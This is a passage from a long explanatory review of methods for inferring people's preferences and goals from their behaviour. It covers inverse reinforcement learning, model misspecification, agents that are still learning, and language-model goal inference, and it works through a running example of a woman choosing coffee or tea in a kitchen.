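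When the network didn't start out optimal and the observer knew no rewards, the score fell to about 3%. Yet this version was the best at predicting agents' moves. On new maps with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 64% for the network that started optimal. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have meant picking the one whose inferred rewards were useless.

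In the interview, Shah said he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. He also mostly agreed with Filan that Boltzmann rationality is a reasonable default, even though a system that assumes it will mistake systematic errors for preferences. Shah was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning artificial general intelligence. For a large task such as designing a city, he expected that a helpful AI would get much less than a fifth of the information it needed from watching people do the task. It would learn the rest by reading, surveying residents and checking its plans with the person it was helping.

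The scores may also overstate how well these methods recover preferences. Shah explained that the scores depended mostly on finding the single best square, so an observer could score well with a poor estimate of everything else.

Schwarzer and colleagues drop the model of the decision procedure. They train a network on pairs of behaviour and known rewards to map what an agent did directly to a reward for any state. It scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test, which suggests that much of the earlier loss came from making a network imitate planning. The method can also handle gestures, which indicate what someone wants without being an attempt to get it.

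### Watching choices between risks

Some choices reveal more than others, even when the observer knows how the agent decides. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to use a carton of milk. She can make two mistakes, pouring away good milk or drinking sour milk. Like almost anyone, she uses milk that is obviously fresh and pours away milk that is obviously sour, so these choices don't show how much she minds each mistake. Her choice is more informative when the carton is two days past its date, because it then depends on how much she minds each one.

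Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, turn this into a method for measuring the strength of a preference. Let c be the cost of pouring away good milk and 1 − c the cost of drinking sour milk, since only their ratio matters. If the milk has probability q of being sour, the expected costs are:

Pouring it away: c(1 − q)

Keeping it: (1 − c)q

Pouring it away is better when q is greater than c, so the point at which Ana switches reveals c. If she keeps a carton that has a 10% chance of being sour and pours away one with a 30% chance, c is between 0.1 and 0.3. Drinking sour milk is then between 2.3 and 9 times as bad for her as wasting good milk.

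Laidlaw and Russell's own example is an emergency-room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. They prove that the observer can estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, from

m = ln(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions, where p measures how many cases fall close to the threshold. If the cases are spread evenly between certainly fresh and certainly sour, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to be 95% sure of c to within 0.05. If a tenth as many cases fall near the threshold, the observer needs 740. If every case is clear, p is 0 and no number of decisions is enough. They also prove that no method can need far fewer decisions in general.

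In Chan and colleagues' work, a person's random errors could reveal how strongly they preferred an option. In this example, Ana can be perfectly consistent because the uncertainty comes from the milk.

The method also works for some systematic errors. A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this can work out how likely a heart attack is from those two measurements alone, and needs to see about as many decisions as before. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, they can still find c under an extra technical condition, but halving the error can then take four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

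The observer must know what kind of error to expect. Laidlaw and Russell show that if the observer knows only that the doctor's decisions are nearly as good as the best possible, even unlimited data may not identify c. Assuming only that an agent is "close to optimal" may therefore not be enough. That assumption did well on Shah and colleagues' grids, but only as a starting point for the network.

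The observer must also know how likely the milk is to be sour, and assume that Ana uses the same probabilities and minimises her expected cost. If she overestimates how fast milk spoils, she will seem to mind sour milk more than she does. Laidlaw and Russell give mathematical results and leave the question of how people actually depart from expected-value reasoning to later work.

### Choosing what to watch

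An observer who can choose the situation should pick one in which the remaining explanations predict different behaviour. *Expected information gain* measures how well a situation does this. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the explanations, and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely explanations have an entropy of 1 bit. If one has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The expected information gain of a situation is

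H now − average H after watching

where the average covers everything the agent might do, weighted by how likely it is. The observer can calculate this in advance, because each explanation already predicts how the agent will behave.

Dubey and colleagues used this measure to compare the trees of hidden rewards on which they tested simulated agents' foresight and memory. Among trees with two to five levels, the expected gain was about zero for two levels and highest for five. But in a separate test of exact inference, the observer identified every combination of foresight and memory on the four-level tree and only 83% on the five-level one. Trees with three or four levels gave the most information per click, which would matter if a participant had little time.

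Picking the largest tree led to the same choice as the full calculation. Kitchens have no measure of difficulty as obvious as tree size, so Ana's observer would probably have to do the calculation. The agents also planned exactly as the observer's model assumed. In addition, a situation chosen to separate two explanations may reveal nothing about a third that the observer hasn't considered.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose a new maze after each round of watching. For each maze, their observer finds the policy that does best on average across the reward functions that are still possible. It then calculates how much less reward that policy is expected to earn than one chosen with knowledge of the true reward function, and watches the agent in the maze where this expected loss is largest. This avoids investigating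 details that would make no difference to a helper, such as the reward of a square nobody would visit.

In their main example, the agent wanted to reach any of three goal squares and avoid lava. The observer saw two runs in each of three mazes and located all three goals and the lava. Watching the agent in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal, because the agent had no reason to go to the others. Randomly generated mazes also failed to reveal all the goals, and some had no route to any of them.

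In four simulated movement tasks, learning from several carefully chosen environments always worked better than a similar method that used only one. On new environments, rewards learned from carefully chosen environments did better than rewards learned from randomly chosen ones in two tasks and slightly worse in the other two. In the maze example, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, so the chosen mazes distinguish between possible rewards but don't test how the agent decides.

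The same idea helps check inference programs. The scenarios in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) vary which restaurants are open and which one an agent walks towards, so a program can't rely only on where the agent ends up.

Experiments also burden the person being watched. *Active Inference with People* (2026) weighs information gain against how desirable the likely outcomes are, for example by penalising tasks that take too long. Ana's observer could do the same to avoid tests that leave her without a drink.

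### Changing what happens to the agent

Sometimes the observer has to interfere with the results of a person's actions. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that watching a person's choices reveals nothing about whether they have one particular kind of bias.

In one model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed with unknown probabilities. The user keeps track of what seems to have worked and chooses by Thompson sampling, a rule that draws a plausible success rate for each option from the user's current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. The observer sees the choices but not whether they succeeded.

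Suppose Ana is trying different jars of coffee, and one of them makes a good cup 60% of the time. She has a fixed bias in how she judges the results, so that she notices 75% of the good cups and mistakes 15% of the bad ones for good. To her, the jar seems to make a good cup this often:

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.51

She therefore treats it exactly as an unbiased person would treat a jar that makes a good cup 51% of the time. She treats every other jar the same way, each with its own adjusted rate. If the two people start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to make any given sequence of choices, however long the observer watches. In simulations with up to 800 choices, every classifier that Biechy and colleagues tried was correct about half the time.

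This depends on the observer not knowing the results. A simulated observer who saw which choices had succeeded could tell the two users apart. Finding out how good the coffee is may therefore be an easier way to distinguish them than interfering with the coffee.

An observer can detect confirmation bias by interfering. Users with this bias become more likely to mistake a failure for a success the more they expect success. The observer makes one option fail every time the user picks it. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, but a user with a strong confirmation bias who already trusts the option keeps seeing successes and keeps choosing it. In simulations, telling the two apart with about 95% accuracy took 16 rounds if the observer could also force the user to choose that option, and 27 if the observer had to wait for the user to choose it. The general formula gave a much more conservative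 limit of 260 rounds. Waiting subjected unbiased users to fewer failures, 9.6 on average instead of 16.1.

The method works only if the user is already confident in the option and has a bias that grows with confidence. If the user has a fixed bias and sometimes overlooks successes but never mistakes a failure for one, forced failures reveal nothing. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether watching alone could reveal a confirmation bias, so their results don't show that intervention is always necessary.

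More experience doesn't necessarily remove such a bias. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of a film recommender whose user is still learning which films they like, so the user's choices should improve with experience. But in Biechy and colleagues' simulations, users with confirmation bias often kept choosing an inferior option, and by 1,000 rounds they had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased users.

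All these users were simulated, and the observer knew exactly how each kind learned. A real person who sticks with a failing option might be stubborn, inattentive or right that something strange is going on. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for ordinary use. They say that researchers should never fabricate outcomes, and should run such tests only when little is at stake and the participants have consented.

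### Tea in the third cupboard

A milder change could settle whether Ana dislikes tea or just doesn't know where it is. Suppose a third cupboard, which she never opened, contained tea, and that both explanations are equally likely after the first morning. The observer considers four changes and estimates how likely she is to make tea in each case.

| Change to the kitchen | Makes tea if she dislikes it | Makes tea if she didn't know where it was | Expected information gain (bits) |
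|---|---|---|---|
| Move the tea to another closed cupboard | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Take the coffee away | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Put the tea on the counter | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Put the tea next to the coffee jar | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Taking the coffee away is a weak test because it doesn't help Ana find the tea, and she might settle for tea even if she dislikes it. Putting the tea on the counter shows her where it is but also makes it easier to reach than the coffee. If the tea is next to the coffee jar, she will see it when she gets her coffee and both will take the same effort, so little changes except what she knows.

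If she makes tea, the probability that she hadn't known where the tea was rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This still assumes that she generally takes what she prefers when she can see it, which the observer can't test here.

If Ana makes coffee, the probability that she dislikes tea rises to 0.9, but only because the table leaves out habit. She may reach for the jar every morning without looking at what is beside it. To test this, the observer could put the tea in the jar's usual place and the coffee one shelf up. If she dislikes tea, she should look for the coffee, but if she was only following a habit, she may well make the tea. Tests that depend on Ana not knowing where the tea is have to come first, because they won't work once she has seen it.

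## How longer observation helps and misleads

An observer who doesn't want to rearrange Ana's kitchen can simply keep watching. Small clues add up quickly. Suppose each thing she does is 1.2 times as likely if she wants coffee as if she wants tea. One such act raises the probability of coffee only from 0.50 to 0.55. But Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios, so thirty acts favour coffee by

1.2³⁰ ≈ 237 to 1

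which is a probability of 0.996. At the pace of Land's tea-makers, thirty acts take less than two minutes. Even an observer who began by thinking tea 1,000 times more likely would reach even odds after 38 acts.

The ratios multiply like this only if the acts are independent, meaning that once the observer knows what Ana wants, one act doesn't help predict the next. If the thirty acts make up six routines, only her six choices of routine count as evidence, and they favour coffee by 1.2⁶, or about 3 to 1. An observer who counts all thirty acts separately will be far too confident.

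### Confident and wrong

The same arithmetic applies to a misspecified model, one that excludes the way Ana really decides. Suppose she likes her coffee black but takes the milk out on 18 mornings out of 30, from an old habit. The observer considers only whether she wants milk, and assumes she takes it out with a probability of 0.73 if she does and 0.27 if she doesn't. Each morning with the milk out multiplies the odds that she wants it by 2.7, and each morning without it divides them by 2.7. There are six more mornings with the milk out than without, which leaves odds of about 400 to 1 that she wants milk.

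The right answer, that Ana was acting out of habit, was not among the candidates. Over a long record, Bayes' rule favours whichever candidate predicts best. Here that was a wrong answer, because its prediction of 0.73 is closer than 0.27 to the 0.6 that Ana's habit produces. Each morning favoured it by only 1.2 to 1 on average, but those odds multiply over many mornings.

The observer could notice that the model fits poorly, but only much later. Someone who wanted milk would take it out on about 22 mornings in 30, so 18 could be chance. After 300 mornings, 180 is clearly too few compared with the 219 the model predicts, but by then the observer's odds that the person wants milk have passed a trillion trillion to one. The observer who left temptation out of the model and concluded that a procrastinator didn't care about her task made the same kind of error.

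### Ninety-nine boring days

Steinhardt and Evans argue that long plans make this problem worse. In their example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if it has some details wrong and misses two days, it does worse than the first model. If a shortcut to the goal then appeared, the first model would wrongly predict that the person carries on with the boring work.

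Bayes' rule favours the goal model more than a count of correct predictions does, because it heavily penalises the enjoyment model's one confident mistake. Suppose the person does boring work on 99 of the hundred days, and the enjoyment model gives boring work a probability of 0.99 every day. If the goal model gives the person's actual behaviour a probability of 0.95 every day, the hundred days favour the goal model by 1.6 to 1. If that probability is 0.94, they favour the enjoyment model by 1.8 to 1. Even after a hundred days of observation, a difference of one percentage point in the goal model's probability can change which model is favoured.

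Ana spends four of her twelve minutes looking through cupboards, which is about 70 acts at the tea-makers' pace. A model in which she enjoys looking through cupboards predicts nearly all of them, but not that she takes out the jar and stops. The recording happens to continue until she drinks the coffee. If it had ended at minute eight, it wouldn't have shown what the search was for. Even the full recording can't show a purpose beyond the kitchen, such as staying awake to study for an exam.

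One objection is that fine details would reveal a person's purpose. People read differently when they are studying for an exam than when they are reading for pleasure. Someone looking for coffee moves jars aside, reads labels and ignores the plates. Each detail might favour a search by only 1.2 to 1, but thirty of them together would be strong evidence.

Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable, but they point to a case where the same expectation failed. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees of nested phrases, so researchers expected models with tree structure to predict text well. Simpler models that treated language as a chain of words predicted the next word better. The tree structure probably mattered only in unusual sentences, so modelling it correctly did little to improve predictions.

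This is good evidence that an imprecise model of the right mechanism can predict worse than a crude model of the wrong one, but weaker evidence that purposes leave few traces. Modern neural language models predict text far better than the old word-chain models, partly because they use words from much further back, so distant structure was worth capturing once a model could do it accurately. The value of fine detail to Ana's observer depends on how well they understand how people search kitchens. If they wrongly expect everyone to start with the top shelf, dozens of her acts will count against the true explanation. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, which in Ana's case would include when she gives up on a cupboard and when she stops searching.

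### What a larger record leaves out

A large collection of recordings may not contain a long record of any one person. Internet services often have short snapshots of many people, and Steinhardt and Evans compare these to opinion polls that question a different sample each time. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points in such polls, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her while 4% switched away.

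Suppose the observer has one-minute clips from hundreds of kitchens instead of twelve minutes of Ana. Thirty per cent of people have milk on the counter at minute four and 28% at minute five. The drop could mean that 2% put it away, or that 12% put it away while 10% took it out. No clip shows anyone taking out milk and returning it unopened, which is the most puzzling thing Ana did. Two people doing different things may have different plans or be at different stages of the same plan.

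Some services follow one person for years, but they miss whatever happens offline. Steinhardt and Evans describe a student whose online record shows months of reading course notes but not the exam or the internship that followed. A sensor on Ana's fridge would record every time she opened the door but wouldn't show how she drank her coffee. Even with a complete record, the observer would have to separate the intentions mixed in it.

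A video can also hide actions. If the camera missed Ana sniffing the milk, she will seem to have changed her mind for no reason. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a film of two pilots, where a nudge of the controls or a nod may be easy to miss. If one pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, a program that labels this an action has already assumed that it reveals something about what the pilot values.

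An observer who is missing information can also misread what a person does. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. If Ana put the milk back because she had just read a message on her phone, watching her for another hour wouldn't reveal what the message was.

Watching someone in many different situations is not always enough either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. A model in which he values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of situations, but most people who know about addiction would hesitate to accept it. One proposed solution is to give more weight to choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, but Ana's twelve minutes may contain no such choice.

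### How wrong a model can be

Since no model of Ana will be exactly right, the observer needs to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a precise question. Let f be the decision procedure that the observer assumes, g the one Ana really uses, and R* her true reward function. With unlimited data, the observer learns her policy, g(R*), and settles on some reward function R that would produce it under the assumed procedure:

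f(R) = g(R*)

The assumed procedure is *robust* to the error if every R the observer could infer is equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate use a weaker standard of equivalence, under which R and R* must have the same best policies, and a stronger one, under which they must rank all policies in the same order. Robustness also requires that the observer would infer an equivalent R if f were correct, and that f can produce every policy Ana might follow.

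| Assumed procedure | Errors it tolerates under the weaker standard | Errors it tolerates under the stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

Ana's milk habit illustrates the Boltzmann entry. She took the milk out on most mornings although she preferred her coffee black, so the observer inferred the wrong preference. If the habit had affected only 12 of the 30 mornings, the odds would have been 400 to 1 in favour of the right preference, but the observer might still have misjudged how strong it was.

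The result for β is consistent with the earlier finding that overestimating it is particularly harmful. With unlimited data, a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, but with twelve minutes of data, overestimating it can also make the observer confident too soon.

Errors in the discount factor γ are different. Suppose Ana discounts at 0.91 and the observer assumes 0.90. The next table compares the chore reward, under which she dislikes fetching milk but enjoys white coffee, with an extreme version of the treat reward. Black coffee is worth 3 under both.

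| | Chore reward | Extreme treat reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching milk | −1 | 454 |
| White coffee | 4 | −496 |
| Both steps together at γ = 0.91 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Both steps together at γ = 0.90 | 2.60 | 7.60 |

If the extreme reward lowers tea with milk by the same 500 as white coffee, Ana behaves identically under both rewards, so no recording can show which one is hers. But an observer who plans for her with γ = 0.90 would make black coffee under the first and fetch the milk under the second. A smaller error in γ wouldn't solve this, because larger rewards could produce the same disagreement. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to work out afterwards which value an agent used.

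An observer's errors about the results of actions have a similar effect. Suppose opening a cupboard has a 50% chance of revealing coffee, but the observer thinks the chance is 60%. Ana's behaviour depends only on the average reward for opening it. An average of 1 could come from a reward of 2 for finding coffee and 0 for not finding it, or from −18 for finding it and 20 for not finding it. At the observer's 60%, the first pair averages 1.2 and the second −2.8.

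The 2022 results treat two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so they don't separate small errors from large ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measure the distance between two reward functions. They first remove the differences that can't affect how a reward ranks policies, such as shaping and scale. The remaining distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ or the model of the environment is even very slightly wrong, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. This holds for all three standard procedures in every environment where actions make some difference.

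A small error in the observed policy can do even more damage. At β = 1, Ana chooses coffee 50.25% of the time if it is worth 0.01 more to her than tea, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. An observer whose estimate is off by half a percentage point may therefore infer the reverse of her preferences, which counts as a distance of 1. Considering only rewards of a fixed overall size doesn't solve this, because most of a large reward can consist of shaping, which has no effect on her behaviour.

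These are worst-case results, and a single pair of troublesome rewards is enough to prove them. Hardly anyone likes fetching milk as much as the extreme treat reward requires. If Ana barely prefers coffee to tea, confusing the two would make almost no difference to her, but the distance doesn't depend on how strong her preferences are. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of plausible rewards might avoid some of the failures, though the observer would have to be sure that the set included the true one. The theorems therefore show that a slightly wrong γ can lead to large errors, not that it usually does. Because the behaviour itself can't rule such errors out, the observer has to rely on a prior.

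### Watching someone who is still learning

All these results assume that Ana's policy stays the same. But she may have been learning where things are while the observer watched. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found that a learner can reveal more about their preferences than someone whose behaviour has settled.

In the simplest example, an agent chooses between two actions, one of which usually yields an apple and the other a banana. A learner doesn't know at first which is which, so an observer can't infer its preference from its first choice. If it gets an apple and repeats the action, it probably prefers apples, and if it switches, bananas. This inference works just as well when the outcomes are completely random. An agent that has finished learning would then have no reason to favour either action, so an observer could infer nothing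 from its choices.

An observer who watches someone learn can even distinguish between rewards that predict the same settled behaviour. Suppose Ana is new to the kitchen and treats anything she hasn't tried as worth 0. She has the milk out, and her only options are white coffee and tea with milk. She makes white coffee once and learns what it is worth to her. Under the chore reward it is worth 4, so at β = 1 she makes it again next time with a probability of 0.98. Under the original treat reward it is worth −1, and the probability is 0.27. Once she has learned the value of both drinks, she makes white coffee 73% of the time under either reward. The starting value of 0 serves the same purpose as the anchor action did earlier, and the observer has to assume it.

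Giles and Chan confirmed the effect in a small simulated environment with four possible rewards that all led to the same settled behaviour. Over 500 runs, the observer learned nothing about the true reward from watching settled agents. At β = 5, the observer became almost certain of the true reward by watching an agent that was still learning.

Results were more mixed on a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions. Learners revealed more at β = 2 and settled agents revealed more at β = 10. In small random environments, a single run by a learner was less informative than one by a settled agent, but a series of runs by a learner was more informative than a series by a settled agent. Repeated runs by a settled agent only show what a nearly optimal run looks like, whereas a learner's changes of behaviour show how it valued many different outcomes.

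The benefit depends on knowing that the agent is learning. On the grid at β = 2, an observer who mistook a learner for a settled agent gave the true reward function a probability barely above its initial 4%, even after 181 runs. Mistaking a settled agent for a learner was about as bad. But a roughly correct model of learning was often enough. Giles and Chan varied how much the learner relied on rewards it had received rather than on its own estimates. For one typical learner, the observer gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% under most of the wrong settings it could have assumed. All these agents were simulated, and the observer could see the outcome of every action.

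*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, from May 2026, examines what an observer can guarantee without seeing the rewards the learner receives. It considers two kinds of learner. For the first, the average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, for example from 0.1 after 100 choices to 0.01 after 10,000. The second chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of each action's value that approach the true value over time.

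| What the observer wants to recover | Learner whose average shortfall shrinks | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Its best action | Possible | Open question |
| Its full action probabilities | Impossible | Open question |
| The value of every action | Impossible | Possible |

For the first kind, the observer can guess that the learner's latest choice is its best one. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a robot that makes Ana whatever she had yesterday loses at most 1 more in total than she lost while learning. With several states, the extra loss is at most the number of states. But someone who makes coffee every morning may love coffee and dislike tea, or may like them equally. Both preferences are consistent with perfect choices, so an observer could not tell which one the person has, however many mornings they watched.

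The observer can estimate a Boltzmann learner's values by counting how often each action occurs and converting the frequencies into values. If Ana has made coffee 15 times and tea 4 times, the estimated difference in value between them is log(15/4)/β, or 1.3 at β = 1. Her early choices distort this estimate, but their influence fades. If the learner's total error grows like the square root of the number of choices, so does the observer's, apart from a logarithmic factor. The observer must know β, and the guarantee holds only after the observer has seen every action at least once. It weakens when some actions are rare.

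A guarantee that wouldn't depend on how rare each action is remains a conjecture. The paper reports no experiments, and real learners may not satisfy either assumption. For example, the simulated users with confirmation bias who kept choosing an inferior option weren't reliably approaching the truth.

These guarantees are for long runs, but in twelve minutes Ana settles on only one drink. A common precaution is to let people practise before recording them. Giles and Chan's results support the precaution when the observer assumes settled behaviour, because their observer that made that assumption wrongly did worst on the earliest runs. For Ana, it would mean discarding the minutes in which she looked through one cupboard, closed it and tried another, but those minutes would be useful to an observer with a good model of how she learns.

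## Language models that propose goals and test them against actions

Most of the methods so far need a list of goals Ana might have and a formal description of what each action does and how much effort it takes, both prepared before she enters the kitchen. Nobody can write these by hand for every kitchen. Large language models, which are trained to predict text in enormous collections of writing, can supply rough versions of both. A language model can suggest that someone who fills a kettle may want tea, and can estimate how unusual it would be for someone who wants black coffee to fetch milk. The observer still has to check these suggestions against what Ana does.

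### Thinking of the right goal

In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues asked how people come up with guesses about another person's goals. They propose that people know which subgoals usually go together, so seeing someone boil a kettle brings tea to mind without a search through everything that person could want. People then drop the guesses that don't fit the person's actions.

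Their method extends Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which keeps a limited number of weighted guesses. After each action, it proposes some new goals that would complete what the agent has already achieved. It works out how someone with each new goal would have acted from the beginning, and gives the goal the weight

P(goal) × P(actions | goal) / Q(goal)

where Q is the probability of proposing that goal. As in SIPS, the method then drops weak guesses.

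Dividing by Q keeps a goal from gaining weight just because the model proposes it often. Suppose the model sees that Ana has boiled a kettle and proposes tea 60% of the time and packet soup 10% of the time, but the two goals are equally common and fit her actions equally well. Each soup proposal then gets six times the weight of a tea proposal, which cancels the difference in how often they are proposed. A goal the model never proposes gets no weight, and no reweighting can correct that.

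The researchers tested this on 100 people, who watched an agent stack lettered blocks and typed the words it might be spelling. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters, which left 145 to 807 possibilities in each of the 16 scenarios. In one example, the agent puts I on top of N and K, which suggests "pink". It then puts T on top of P, which makes no sense if it needs the P next to spell "pink".

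The overlap between a model's guesses and people's, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.35 for the combined method with only two guesses in memory. It was 0.31 for an exact calculation over every possible word, and 0.30 for a method that completed words without checking them against the actions. Two halves of the human group overlapped by 0.44, so people matched each other better than the best model matched them. People were also slow to drop wrong early guesses. When the first moves towards "mother" suggested "atom" and "custom", people kept those guesses for a while, much as Ana's observer might keep tea in mind after she puts the milk back. People may be even slower to drop guesses than the analysis found, because it excluded 139 of the 800 responses in which people added guesses but never removed any.

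An open list of goals makes the task much harder. On average, people gave the true word a probability of only 0.14, and the combined method with ten guesses gave it 0.18.

### Combining words with actions

Ana's observer has heard nothing useful so far. Suppose she now says, "Could you pass me the jar?" There is a jar of coffee and a jar of jam, and she may want tea, coffee or toast. If the three goals are equally likely at first, the observer can multiply the probability of her words by the probability of her having filled the kettle:

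| Goal | Probability of asking for "the jar" | Probability of filling the kettle | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Coffee | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| Toast and jam | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Her words alone would leave coffee at 0.49, and the kettle alone would leave it at 0.47.

The difficult part of inferring a goal from an instruction is estimating how likely a person with that goal would be to say it. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used GPT-3, an early large language model, to make this estimate. For each possible goal, a planner works out what a person and a robot would do, a program picks out the robot's important steps, and GPT-3 estimates how likely someone would be to express those steps in the words the person used. The method's judgements about a team's goal correlated with people's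 at 0.965 when both were based on the instruction and the actions, and at 0.925 when both were based on the actions alone.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system that helps the person it observes. CLIPS assumes that the person makes a plan for both of them, follows it with Boltzmann noise and describes part of it aloud. It puts a prior on the noise parameter β instead of fixing it. In one problem, the person lays three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and CLIPS has to infer that it should fetch three of each.

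If a helper has been standing still and counts that as part of the person's plan, it will conclude that the person wants something that needs no help. CLIPS avoids this by learning only from what the person does and says.

The researchers wrote 30 problems in a version of the keys-and-gems maze with four possible gems, and 25 in VirtualHome, a simulated home. The table shows the average probability given to the true goal.

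| Evidence | Keys and gems | VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| People, with actions and words | 0.67 | – |

GPT-4V, a model that reads images and text, scored 0.29 in the maze, barely better than guessing. Using both instructions and actions helped partly because the researchers deliberately made many instructions ambiguous without the actions. CLIPS also needs a list of possible goals, because it evaluates every one.

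### Letting the language model build the explanation

The observer must also decide which hidden causes, such as goals and beliefs, to consider. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model makes this choice. It then proposes a few values for each and estimates the probabilities used in Bayes' rule, such as how likely Ana is to open the first cupboard if she wants tea and thinks the tea is there.

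AutoToM starts with only the latest step and as few hidden variables as possible. It scores each version of the explanation by

U = −H − α × number of hidden variables

where H is the entropy of the answer, and α is a small cost that discourages complicated explanations. If the score is too low, AutoToM adds another hidden variable, and if that doesn't help, it includes an earlier step.

Suppose AutoToM is asked whether Ana thinks there is tea in the first cupboard. A model that includes only what she has seen and what she believes gives a probability of 0.5, because she hasn't looked inside yet. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.693. At α = 0.02, the penalty for two variables is 0.04, so the score is −0.733. Adding her goal lets AutoToM use the fact that she is opening that cupboard. If this raises the probability to 0.9, the score improves to −0.385 despite the penalty for a third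 variable.

In one of the paper's examples, AutoToM accepts any score of at least −0.693. With three hidden variables, a probability of about 0.67 would be enough. A more serious weakness is that the score depends on certainty, not on how well the explanation fits. An explanation that leaves out Ana's milk habit may give a more confident answer than one that includes it, and so score better.

AutoToM using GPT-4o averaged 81% across five sets of questions about characters' mental states, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone. A version in which the researchers chose the hidden variables scored 83%, so automating that choice lowered the score only slightly.

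One of these sets, MMToM-QA, resembles Ana's cupboard search. It has 600 two-choice questions about 134 videos of a simulated person looking for something at home. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, report separate results for beliefs and goals, including those of their own system, PIP-ToM:

| | Belief questions | Goal questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 88.5% |
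| GPT-5.4 alone | 98.0% | 49.7% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 96.7% | 69.3% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 99.7% | 90.3% |

GPT-5.4 almost always correctly inferred where the person thought things were, but did no better than chance at inferring what the person was looking for.

PIP-ToM builds on AutoToM's kind of inference. It records what each person could have seen or heard, and adjusts the language model's estimates accordingly. If somebody moves Ana's coffee while she is out of the room, the observer needs to remember that she doesn't know. In a separate test on 50 stories, keeping these records raised accuracy about a character's beliefs from 22% to 99% in cases where an object moved while the character wasn't looking. But Liao and colleagues warn that PIP-ToM's scores may not be calibrated, so answers with a score of 0.9 may not be right 90% of the time. This matters more for deciding whether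 to interrupt Ana than for answering questions.

### Rewarding hypotheses that explain the actions

A helper can't keep calling a large language model for every candidate goal after every step Ana takes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, move most of that work into training. They train a small language model to read what has happened so far and output several hypotheses about the person, each with a probability. Nobody tells the model what the person really wanted. Its reward is

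R = Σ qᵢ [log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

Here mᵢ is a hypothesis and qᵢ is the probability the model assigns to it. The likelihood, P(actions | mᵢ), comes from a planner or a second, larger language model, and P(mᵢ) is the prior. The last term is the entropy of the model's answer, which rewards the model for spreading probability across hypotheses.

Suppose Ana has just taken out the milk, and the model proposes tea and black coffee as goals. Each has a prior of 0.4, leaving 0.2 for other goals. As before, fetching milk has a likelihood of 0.73 if she wants tea and 0.27 if she wants coffee. The logarithms in square brackets are −1.23 for tea and −2.23 for coffee.

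| Model's answer | Weighted logarithms | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea 100% | −1.23 | 0 | −1.23 |
| Tea 95%, coffee 5% | −1.28 | 0.20 | −1.08 |
| Tea 73%, coffee 27% | −1.50 | 0.58 | −0.92 |
| Tea 50%, coffee 50% | −1.73 | 0.69 | −1.04 |

The best answer is the one Bayes' rule would give. Without the entropy term, the model would do best by assigning all the probability to tea, and a helper would fetch the teabags too soon.

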